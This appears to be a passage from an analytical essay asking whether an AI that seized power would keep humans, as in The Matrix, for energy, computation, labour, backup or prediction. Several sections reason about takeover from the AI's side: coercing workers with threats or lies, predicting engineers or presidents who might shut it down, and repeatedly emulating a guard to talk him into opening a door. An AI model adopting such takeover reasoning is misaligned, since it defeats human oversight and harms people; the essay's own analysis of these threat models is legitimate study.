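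The largest human brain sample mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and that the original release included only 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000. At present speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The cost of reconstruction has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

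Even a perfect map of the brain might not be enough. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once precisely enough to catch each signal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a recording of a human brain to remain out of reach. An AI would therefore have to work out how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody can do this reliably yet, even for small animals.

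Research on flies shows the uses and limits of a connectome. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues covered more than 127,000 fly neurons, all greatly simplified, and matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a model based on this work to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the brain model but not its new link to the body. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, though a mouse brain has over 500 times as many neurons, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

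After the September release, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw.

Simulations have already reached the size of a human brain, but they don't emulate any particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues that had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring came from MRI and similar scans, which show the rough routes between brain regions but not individual connections. The simulation held no particular person's memories because the data didn't include any.

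### The computing power for one person and for everyone

Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain. The first takes the computation needed to imitate the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, which engineers have already done, and scales it up to the whole brain. This gives about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The second multiplies the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by how often they fire, and gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. He thinks efficient hardware might need fewer operations, because much of the brain's machinery may be spare capacity that compensates for unreliable parts.

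He then estimates the computation in all human mental history:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

Bostrom gives the result as 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations, but his factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10<sup>34</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup>, about 15 times as much. The error hardly affects his conclusion, because a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. At that speed, it could simulate every human life so far in at most about 15 millionths of a second.

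Bostrom's view that emulating people would be more efficient than keeping them in pods is very plausible if the AI has planet-sized computers. The more efficient option would depend on the hardware and on how much detail a brain emulation needs if the AI had just taken power.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 700 watts. If such chips could run a brain model at full efficiency, emulating one person would take 70 watts by Bostrom's lowest estimate, which is less than a body uses, and 70 kilowatts by his highest. At the higher figure, eight billion emulations would draw 560 terawatts, 28 times humanity's present energy use, while eight billion pods at 300 watts each would draw 2.4 terawatts.

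More detailed models would need much more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed model of a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100 chips. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts to simulate one person, who could not form new memories because the model leaves out long-term learning. Programs that update a connection only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude. But estimates in the 2008 roadmap that their report builds on run as high as 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. Simulating one person at that level of detail on H100 chips would take four times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

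### Whether anyone is there

The emulated version keeps people only if software can be conscious. Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the view that a mind depends on the right pattern of computation and not on the material that carries it out, and he offers no new argument for it. He needs only a modest form of this view, in which copying the brain's processes in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would be enough, though copying a person's behaviour might not be.

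If the assumption that emulations are conscious is false, an AI that scanned everyone and ran the scans would have killed the human race and filled a world with programs that talk as if they were alive. No experiment on the programs' behaviour could settle whether they are conscious, since a faithful emulation of someone who says she is conscious would say so too.

For many purposes, such as getting answers, predictions or work, an emulation without conscious experience would be as useful to the AI as one with it. Consciousness would matter to an AI whose goals required conscious humans, or that wanted to bargain with someone who cared about them. If such an AI had any doubt that emulations were conscious, it would have a reason to keep at least some biological people.

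### A person in storage

The 2008 roadmap's lowest estimate for the data in a human brain model is 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 625 terabytes. About twenty large hard drives could hold it, and they would use no power while switched off. The AI would have to copy the data every decade or so, before the drives deteriorated.

DNA lasts longer and takes less room. It can last for thousands of years if it stays cold and dry. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported storing data in DNA at 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, 625 terabytes would weigh about three milligrams, and scans of all eight billion people would weigh about 23 tonnes.

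A cautious AI might keep the original images in case it had missed something important. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes per brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The best compression so far shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128, to around 20 exabytes, which would fit in roughly 100 grams of DNA.

Making the scan takes the most energy. If each of those 30,000 microscopes drew five kilowatts, scanning one brain would take 150 megawatts for ten years, as much power as 1.5 million people get from food. An AI without better microscopes would use far less energy by keeping someone in a pod for life. It could also postpone the scan by preserving the brain with chemicals and storing the tissue, about 1.4 kilograms per person. Nobody has yet shown that a preserved human brain retains everything an emulation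 would need, but an AI with no urgent use for people could wait to find out.

### The three forms compared

The energy figures for pods and emulations are for continuous operation with 2020s technology. Better computers would reduce the figure for emulations much more than the one for pods, because a living body will always need food.

| Form | Energy per person | Technology still missing | What the AI can get | What it cannot get |
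|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod version | A few hundred watts, including 100 watts of food; over 5,000 watts if the food grows under lamps | A link that writes convincing sensations into the brain and lasts a lifetime | A living, conscious person who responds in real time | Copies, reruns or a person who thinks faster |
| Emulated version | 70 watts to 70 kilowatts on Bostrom's estimates; about 70 megawatts for a moderately detailed model | Whole-brain scanning, and a way to infer how neurons behave from their structure | A person it can copy, pause, edit, rerun and perhaps speed up | A biological human, or proof that the emulation is conscious |
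| Stored scan | Almost nothing, after a very expensive scan | Whole-brain scanning | The information in a brain, and the option of running it later | Answers, work or experience while the scan is in storage |

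## Computation: human brains as processors and workers

Many viewers prefer to think that the machines in *The Matrix* keep people for their brains rather than their body heat. This is a more serious motive than the one Morpheus gives, because almost any AI would want more computing power, and a brain may still do some kinds of work with far less energy than a computer.

### The story about the script

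According to a popular story, the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed *The Matrix*, first had the machines use people as processors, but studio executives thought audiences wouldn't understand this and asked for batteries. *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, a page on a personal website, calls the story "persistent rumors". Game Rant accepts that the plan changed, but says nobody has definitively explained why.

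The story has no known first-hand source. In 1999 the film's cinematographer, Bill Pope, told the journalist Christopher Probst that the machines were "using them as batteries drawing off the BTUs we produce". Pope may not have known about every early draft, but he gave no hint of a different idea.

The studio did find the script confusing. SlashFilm's *The Wachowskis' Pitch For The Matrix* quotes Lorenzo di Bonaventura, the Warner Brothers executive who bought it, as recalling that "nobody understood it". But his colleagues were confused about how a man could sit in a room while living in a machine, and making the humans batteries would not have explained that. The editor Zach Staenberg recalls in *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels* that after a test screening, the studio asked only that five to ten minutes be cut.

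Screen Rant comes closest to supporting the story. It reports that the Wachowskis mentioned in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea", but it doesn't say what the idea was. Even this is doubtful, because the Wachowskis usually left the commentaries on their films to other people. By contrast, Lilly Wachowski has confirmed another change to the script. According to Dazed, she told BBC News that the character Switch was originally a man in the real world and a woman in the Matrix.

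The rumour may have started with Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath". Gaiman wrote it for the film's website after reading the script, according to the blog post *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. In the story, aliens bomb the Earth and kill 200,000 people whom the machines had wired together as a central processing unit. The narrator believes that the machines use most of each person's brain "to crunch numbers and store information" and leave a tiny fraction for dreaming. Matrix Resolutions guesses in *Matrix Comics* that the Wachowskis originally wanted Morpheus to say this. Gaiman could have found the idea in the script or made it up.

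The idea is older than the film. In Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels, which began in 1989, AIs run the portals through which people travel between planets, and secretly use the travellers' brains for computing as they step through. This takes fewer resources than the film's arrangement, because Simmons's humans feed and house themselves.

August (2009), in *Why do the machines need humans?*, proposed that the captives form "a fleshy cloud computer" that runs the Matrix itself. That would be circular if the brains did nothing else, since the machines would no longer need them once the Matrix was switched off. His rewritten speech for Morpheus gives a better reason, that human brains can imagine and create in ways silicon can't.

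### Operations per joule

A human brain uses about 20 watts. To judge whether that is efficient, an AI would have to know how much computing the brain does.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020) collected estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He measured computing in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a simple step such as multiplying two numbers. One of his methods, like Bostrom's second estimate, counts the signals that pass through synapses:

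10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, if someone had the right software.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 1,000 watts, according to its datasheet. That is about 2.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. The table compares this with a brain at three points in Carlsmith's range, first counting only the energy the brain uses, then counting the energy used by the whole body that keeps it alive.

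| Computing power of the brain | Counting the brain's 20 watts | Counting the body's 100 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | The chip is 4.5 times as efficient | The chip is about 22 times as efficient |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | The brain is about 22 times as efficient | The brain is 4.4 times as efficient |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | The brain is about 2,200 times as efficient | The brain is about 440 times as efficient |

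The result depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing speed, which is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Counting the whole body's power use instead of the brain's changes the result by only a factor of five. The brain matches the chip's energy efficiency at 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s if the AI counts the brain's 20 watts, and at 2.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s if it counts the body's 100 watts.

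A whole pod uses 300 watts, so the brain would have to do about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to match the chip's energy efficiency. If the brain's food grew under lamps, it would have to do more than 10<sup>16</sup>. The chip has overheads too, since a complete server draws nearly twice as much power per chip as the chip alone. But a B200 does four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which may be precise enough to represent the strength of a synapse.

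A person in a pod is slightly more efficient than the best-known chips of 2026, assuming Carlsmith's central figure and food that doesn't come from an indoor farm. This is the strongest case for the processor motive, and much stronger than the case for using humans as batteries.

But Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to replace a brain, and nobody can use a brain to run that many operations on any task they choose. Widjaja, in *Comparing the Intrinsic Hardware Efficiency of the Human Brain with Silicon-Based Computers*, notes that brains specialise in survival tasks such as spotting colours, and computers in mathematical operations. Someone who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses about 6,000 joules in her brain alone, while a computer can do it with less than a billionth of a joule. The comparison in the table therefore applies only to the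 tasks that brains do well.

### How far the brain is from the limits of physics

An AI deciding whether to keep billions of people would also want to know how much better computers could still get. If the brain is already close to the physical limits of computing, brains might remain useful for a long time.

The Landauer limit is the least energy that must be given off as heat when one bit of information is erased. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure, a bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. Halving the number of possible states lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes this much heat:

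E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 K, the limit is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit erased. A brain running at the limit on 20 watts could erase almost 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If it has 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, that would be more than 30 million bits per synapse per second, though most synapses pass on a signal about once a second or less.

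Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamic limits allow. Carlsmith's central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second implies a similar gap. On 20 watts, each operation takes 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, about seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* defends the opposite view, that the brain is close to the practical limits. He later wrote that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth". Cannell's main objection is that one operation involves much more than one bit. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength and adds the result to others, using physical quantities such as numbers of ions. Heat makes those numbers fluctuate, so a precise result needs many ions, just as a poll needs many respondents. Cannell adds that computers and the brain both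 spend most of their energy moving signals along wires.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a detailed reply to Cannell. Critics of his argument say that it treats features of brains as if they were laws of physics. A computer can represent any number up to 1,023 with ten bits of binary code, whereas representing it by a quantity of ions may take a thousand of them. The energy lost in a wire also depends on its material, its shape and the way it carries the signal. Yudkowsky asked why even complicated work by a synapse should require pumping thousands of ions and other molecules in and out.

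The dispute became well known enough that one reader offered a prize, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, because the analysis impressed him but he couldn't tell whether it was correct. Several physicists had already discussed the subject with Carlsmith. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes near Landauer's limit. His example is the nerve signal to kick a leg, which carries a simple message but uses far more energy than the limit requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert similarly observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its output.

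Landauer's limit gives a correct upper bound on the brain's computation, but the bound may be far too high. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares this method to estimating the number of fraudulent votes in an American election from the world's population. He still considers the bound useful as an answer to people who think nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

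The critics have the better argument about physics, but even if Cannell were right, it would do little to support the Matrix scenario. *Brain Efficiency* discusses the implications for the speed of AI progress, since an AI that only matched the brain's efficiency would already have used up most of the possible improvement. An AI with captives could replace them with artificial brains that were no more efficient than human ones. Each would run on 20 watts without a body, which is a fifth of what a human body uses and less than a tenth of what a pod uses.

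### Getting anything out of a brain

So far the comparison has assumed that an AI could use all of a brain's computing power. In practice, it could use very little.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. Zheng and Meister find similar rates for people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and for players of fast video games. The senses take in information millions of times faster, but nearly all of it is lost before a person makes a decision.

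At that rate, eight billion people would produce 80 billion bits per second, about a tenth of what one fast port on a data-centre switch can carry. This makes brains almost useless for jobs that need a lot of data back quickly, though it isn't a problem when a very hard question has a short answer, such as "yes". An AI might get round the limit by reading neural activity directly, but it would need millions of electrodes per person and would have to know what the signals meant.

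Neurons are also slow. Few can fire more than several hundred times a second, while a chip goes through about two billion cycles a second. In "Goliath", the machines speed up the simulation so that ten years pass for the narrator in 37 minutes. His brain would have to run about 140,000 times faster than normal, so a neuron that usually fires once a second would have to fire 140,000 times a second, which no neuron can do.

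A computer can also load a different program in seconds. The brain's program is mostly its wiring, and changing it takes years of school and practice. In the film, the rebels download skills directly into their heads, as Neo does with kung fu, but nobody knows how to do this with a real brain. A teacher also cannot copy what one pupil has learned into the others, whereas an AI company can train a model once and run it on thousands of machines.

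Finally, the captive is already using large parts of the brain to see a street, walk along it and worry about money, whether or not the street is real. Brain scans show activity throughout the brain, contrary to the popular claim that humans use only 10% of it. The narrator of "Goliath" seems to have something like that claim in mind. If the machines took over the captive's brain tissue for their own calculations, nobody would be left to experience the simulated world, and they would have no reason to run one. They could instead use tissue that was never part of a person, or keep the bodies unconscious.

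### Work in disguise

An AI could avoid most of these problems by using people for tasks they can already do. It could present useful work as jobs, puzzles or games, supplying the data through the simulation and reading the answers from people's ordinary actions. An accountant in the Matrix might really be checking the machines' logistics. The AI would not have to install a new program in the brain, and it would have a reason to keep people awake in a world that made them want to work.

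Real projects have shown that this can be done. In the ESP Game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn created in 2003, two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. The words they agreed on became labels for image searches. In four months, 13,630 players produced almost 1.3 million labels.

Von Ahn's reCAPTCHA was closer to the Matrix, because many users didn't know they were working. They had to type two distorted words to prove to a website that they were human. One of the words was already known, and the other was one that software had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper. In its first year, people deciphered more than 440 million words this way, with an accuracy of over 99%.

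People have also solved harder problems by playing games. In Foldit, a game from the University of Washington, players fold proteins into stable shapes. In 2011 they took about three weeks to model an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to work out the enzyme's structure. Other methods had failed for more than a decade.

AI has since caught up with all three. Software now labels pictures and reads blurred words. In 2024 researchers in Zurich reported a program that solved every image puzzle a later version of reCAPTCHA gave it. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of most proteins from their sequences, and by 2022 it had done so for more than 200 million. The answers people gave in such projects can help train the software that replaces them, so disguised work could be useful until the AI had collected enough examples.

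Human labor would also need a lot of energy per hour of work. A pod that draws 300 watts for eighty years uses about 210,000 kilowatt-hours. If its occupant worked 1,800 hours a year for forty years, as many people do today, each hour of work would take about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, enough to run almost three B200 chips for an hour. The machines could reduce this to about half a kilowatt-hour by making people work sixteen hours a day from age ten to eighty, but they would then have to keep very tired people from making mistakes.

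August's suggestion that humans supply creativity is the most plausible reason for such an AI to want them anyway. A related suggestion is that humans would add a useful variety of perspectives. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* replies that a superintelligence could design many AI minds, which might differ from one another far more than people do and use less energy. It adds that a human and an AI playing chess together beat a human but lose to an AI playing alone, and that doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself.

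These examples come from narrow tasks, and people may keep an advantage for longer in others, such as judging what is funny. But the motive supports the Matrix scenario only if an AI could run a convincing world, take over the real one and invent billions of suitable jobs, yet couldn't do those jobs itself. That combination is possible but unlikely to last.

The argument changes if the humans are emulated, because the AI would then supply the processors and gain only the program, a human mind with human skills. It could copy its best worker a million times and would then have no use for the rest of humanity. Even those copies would be worth running only if they needed less computing power than the AI's own software.

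### Neurons without people

If an AI wanted living neurons, it could grow them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play *Pong*, a simple tennis game. Electrodes under the cells signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Within five minutes, their rallies were getting longer.

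In 2023, a team led by Feng Guo at Indiana University used a brain organoid, a small ball of tissue grown from stem cells, to process recordings of speech. After training, the system could identify, with about 78% accuracy, which of eight people was speaking. In 2024, the Swiss company FinalSpark described a service that lets researchers run experiments on sixteen organoids over the internet. Each organoid lasts about a hundred days.

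In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer that uses living neurons, for about $35,000. Its pumps, filters and temperature control keep the cells alive for up to six months. In 2026 a developer used the company's technology to get cultured neurons to play the shooting game *Doom*. They played better than chance but far worse than a person.

These devices currently need far more power than a human body to keep the same number of neurons alive. A rack of thirty CL1s uses up to 1,000 watts, or about 33 watts per unit. Holding as many neurons as one brain would take more than 100,000 units, which would draw about 3.6 megawatts. A human body supports that many on 100 watts.

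That advantage comes from the crude life support for cultures, not from any limit on what tissue can do outside a person. An AI that could build billions of pods could probably build better life support. It would still have to retrain each new culture when the old one died, since nobody can copy a trained network of living cells. Scientists disagree about whether larger cultures could have experiences, but even cultures that did would not need a simulation of the world in 1999, because their cells would never have had a body.

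### Workers before robots

The AI may need humans more for physical labor than for computation. A new AI might control every computer on Earth and still depend on people to repair power lines, mine copper and make chips. TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, and its factories need supplies from thousands of other firms. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them would soon run out of spare parts and then electricity.

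The need for human workers is a good reason for an AI to keep people alive for a time, perhaps for years, but not to put them in pods, because someone lying in a pod can't repair a power line. The AI would want its workers healthy, mobile and outside, and could get them to work with wages, threats or lies. In "Goliath", the machines have to wake the narrator and take him out of his pod when they need him to fly a spacecraft.

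A captive could do physical work through a robot. Since 2021, a café in Tokyo has employed people with severe paralysis to serve customers by controlling robots from their homes or hospital beds. An AI could similarly have someone stack shelves in a simulated shop while, unknown to her, a robot copied her movements in a real warehouse. But this would require robots with good hands. Once the AI had those, it would need people only to steer them, and every hour of steering would give it more examples to learn the skill from.

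An AI would therefore depend most on human labour just after a takeover, when it would be least able to build pods. By the time it had the robots to run the pods, it would no longer need that labour.

### Humans as a backup

Some people have argued that AI will always need something from humans and will therefore preserve them. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had trouble finding serious versions of this claim for *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), their survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. The novelist Samuel Butler made an early version in 1863, when he argued that machines would need people to help them reproduce. His argument held for steam engines but no longer applies once robots can build robots.

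Another example builds on the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas argued that people can see that the statement is true, so a human mind can't be a machine. Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply, which is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and for a complicated system they usually don't. Even if Lucas were right, occasional help with arithmetic would give an AI little reason to run a world full of people.

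The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested a better motive in an interview with the economist James Miller. An AI might keep humans as a backup because, if all machines disappeared, people would by their nature eventually build advanced technology again. Vinge also thought it would be very hard for machines to remove all their dependencies on living things. An AI that wasn't sure it had found every dependency would have a reason to be careful about killing people, at least until it had tested its independence.

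A backup has to survive whatever destroys the original. People in pods would die within minutes or hours of a general breakdown. They would also be too weak to rebuild anything, and would know only what the simulation had taught them. A few thousand free people with tools, seeds and a library would be a much better backup and would need far less attention. In the film, Zion would be a better backup than the fields of pods.

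Humans would also be a slow and unreliable backup for this particular AI. They took thousands of years to get from farming to computers, and the next AI they built might have different goals from the first. An AI that wanted its goals to survive would do better to store copies of itself in places far apart, such as underground and on the Moon, with robots to restart them.

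## Knowledge: humans as something to study and predict

Foreseeing events helps an AI reach almost any goal, so almost any AI would want knowledge, including some knowledge of people. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes this practical interest in truth from an interest in truth for its own sake, such as a child's love of dinosaurs. A practical interest in people lasts only as long as predictions about them are useful.

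An AI could use simulated humans to predict particular people who might interfere with its plans, to replay history and learn how civilisations and AIs arise, or to study humanity as a complex system worth observing. These motives are harder to dismiss than using humans for power or computation, because the AI wants information about humans themselves. However, it may not need to keep anyone's mind running to get that information.

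### Predicting people who still matter

An AI most needs to predict people while they can still stop it. It might need to predict whether an engineer would notice missing computing power, or whether a president would cut off a country's electricity to shut it down. Once the AI controls the world, neither matters. It would still have to predict any captives, but it could avoid this by not keeping any.

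Emulation would probably come too late to help an AI predict the engineer's behavior. The current method of mapping a brain destroys it, so scanning her would kill her and leave no behavior to predict. The emulation might still reveal her passwords or help the AI predict her colleagues. A scanner that left the brain intact would be more useful, but an AI is unlikely to have one while engineers can still switch it off.

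### Mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an AI that makes predictions by simulating people in detail could commit what he called mind crime, which is mistreating minds that matter morally and exist within the AI's own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. The summary also lists blackmail as a reason for such simulations, though that motive concerns bargaining rather than learning.

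An AI could commit mind crime without intending to create anyone. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that the best predictive model of a human might be detailed enough to be a person itself. An AI that kept improving its predictions could then create people by running such models. *Mindcrime* raises the same problem for simulations of alien civilisations.

For example, an AI that wanted to persuade a guard to open a door could emulate him, try an opening sentence, watch him for a minute, and then reset him and try another. After 10,000 attempts, the emulations would have had about a week of experience in total. If they were conscious, each would have remembered the guard's whole life and believed he was still living it.

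In a narrow sense this is a Matrix, because it puts a conscious person, the guard, in a simulated place without his knowledge. It may be the most plausible kind, since every second of his experience is useful to the AI. But the simulated world only has to contain a corridor and a door, and nobody lives in it for more than a minute. Running the guard any longer would use computing power without giving the AI any more useful information.

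### Whether prediction needs a mind

The main objection is that an AI may be able to predict people without simulating anyone's mind. People predict their friends quite well without modeling their neurons, and language models can already predict some of what a stranger will say.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built behavioural models of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistently people reproduce their own answers.

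To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, survey answers or both, but withheld the answers it had to predict. They also removed survey questions that closely repeated the interview. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and a 2026 revision reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The table gives the revised results for the General Social Survey.

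| Source of the predicted answers | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, every time | 59.3% |
| Language model given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model with the same material, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
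| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model with both the interview and the survey answers was about 92% as accurate as the people themselves. Always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The model closed about two-thirds of the 20-percentage-point gap between that method and people's own consistency.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the predictions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An AI could therefore roughly predict people's opinions from less than half an hour of conversation with each person, without scanning anyone.

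Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in good results. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

### Where behavioural models fail

A wider range of tests gave worse results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. Each twin had access to its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy, creativity and luxury goods, and compared the twins with the people they imitated on 164 outcomes.

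On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, models that knew only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins captured the differences between people perfectly. Peng and colleagues found that the twins often gave stereotyped answers, represented some groups better than others, and were more rational than people.

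The difference between the two studies comes partly from measurement. Predicting a new reaction to a luxury brand is also harder than predicting one opinion from many others. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

Newer models and richer material seem to reduce stereotyping. In the 2026 revision, simulations built only from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the interview and surveys were added, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

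The improvement did not extend to the games. In one of them, the dictator game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing, but many people give some away. Across the five games, the simulations with the most information about a person had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players were more inclined to maximise their earnings than the real people were.

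*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same fault in tests of judgement, where the twins resembled the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks. It suggests that training may be responsible, since rewarding language models for correct and helpful answers could suppress the intuitive mistakes that people make.

These studies cover only a small part of what an AI might want to predict. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that researchers lack good datasets and tests for simulating real individuals on a large scale, and that many existing datasets contain only multiple-choice questions. None of the studies described here tested whether a model could predict how someone would behave during a coup or an invasion.

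### Whether the failures call for emulation

An accurate emulation would probably not be excessively rational, because it would copy the causes of a person's behaviour, including whatever makes her generous or careless. But simpler remedies could fix many of the failures.

An AI would have far more data than an interview provides. It could have years of someone's messages, purchases and movements, which record what she did as well as what she said about herself. Park and colleagues mention earlier work in which a record of everyday computer use helped a model predict a person's later behaviour and estimate its confidence in those predictions.

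A known error can also be corrected. In the five psychology experiments, the best-informed simulations typically predicted effects about five times too large, but they ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual sizes. Dividing each prediction by five would remove much of the error. Five experiments are too few to show that this correction would work in general, but it would take much less effort than scanning a thousand brains.

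Emulation has its own limit, because a copy of someone's brain might show the range of things she could do but couldn't reliably show which of them she would do on a given day. When people were asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time, and the copy would have moods and changes of mind too.

Emulating a person might be worthwhile to predict how she would respond to events unlike anything in her past, or to learn something she has never told anyone. That gives the AI a reason to scan a few important people and run them briefly, but not to keep billions of others running.

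### Replaying history

An AI might want to learn about people who are dead or who never existed. In his 2005 essay, Bostrom suggests that future historians might build a Matrix to learn about their own past or explore a different one. If Napoleon had conquered Europe in their world, they might run ours to see what would have happened if he had lost. Artists might also build simulated worlds, much as we make films and operas, and tourists might visit them to holiday in another age.

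Art and tourism are plausible motives for our descendants but less so for an AI, because they require something like human tastes. The historians' motive applies more easily to an AI. It could want to know how civilisations develop, why some build AI and what kinds they build, because it might meet those AIs.

One long-lasting world would be a poor way to find out. Suppose the AI wants to know in what share p of histories people build AI before they fight a nuclear war. If it runs n independent histories and counts, its typical error (the standard error) is:

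√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an outcome has a probability of one half, an estimate of that probability has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 simulated runs and half a point after 10,000. A single world shows only once whether the outcome occurs, however long the world lasts and however many people live in it. The AI would learn more by running many histories from different starting conditions and stopping each one once the result was clear.

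The AI would need emulations for this, because it can't speed up or reset people in pods. Bostrom notes that a civilisation with enough computing power could run its Matrices one after another or many at once.

The film's Matrix would be especially unhelpful because it reproduces the end of the twentieth century, just before people in the story built AI, and so leaves out the events an AI would most want to study. A simulation that included those events might not run for long after them. Bostrom suggests in his 2003 paper that simulating a technologically mature civilisation could take so much computing power that the simulators would end the run when the simulated people were about to reach that stage.

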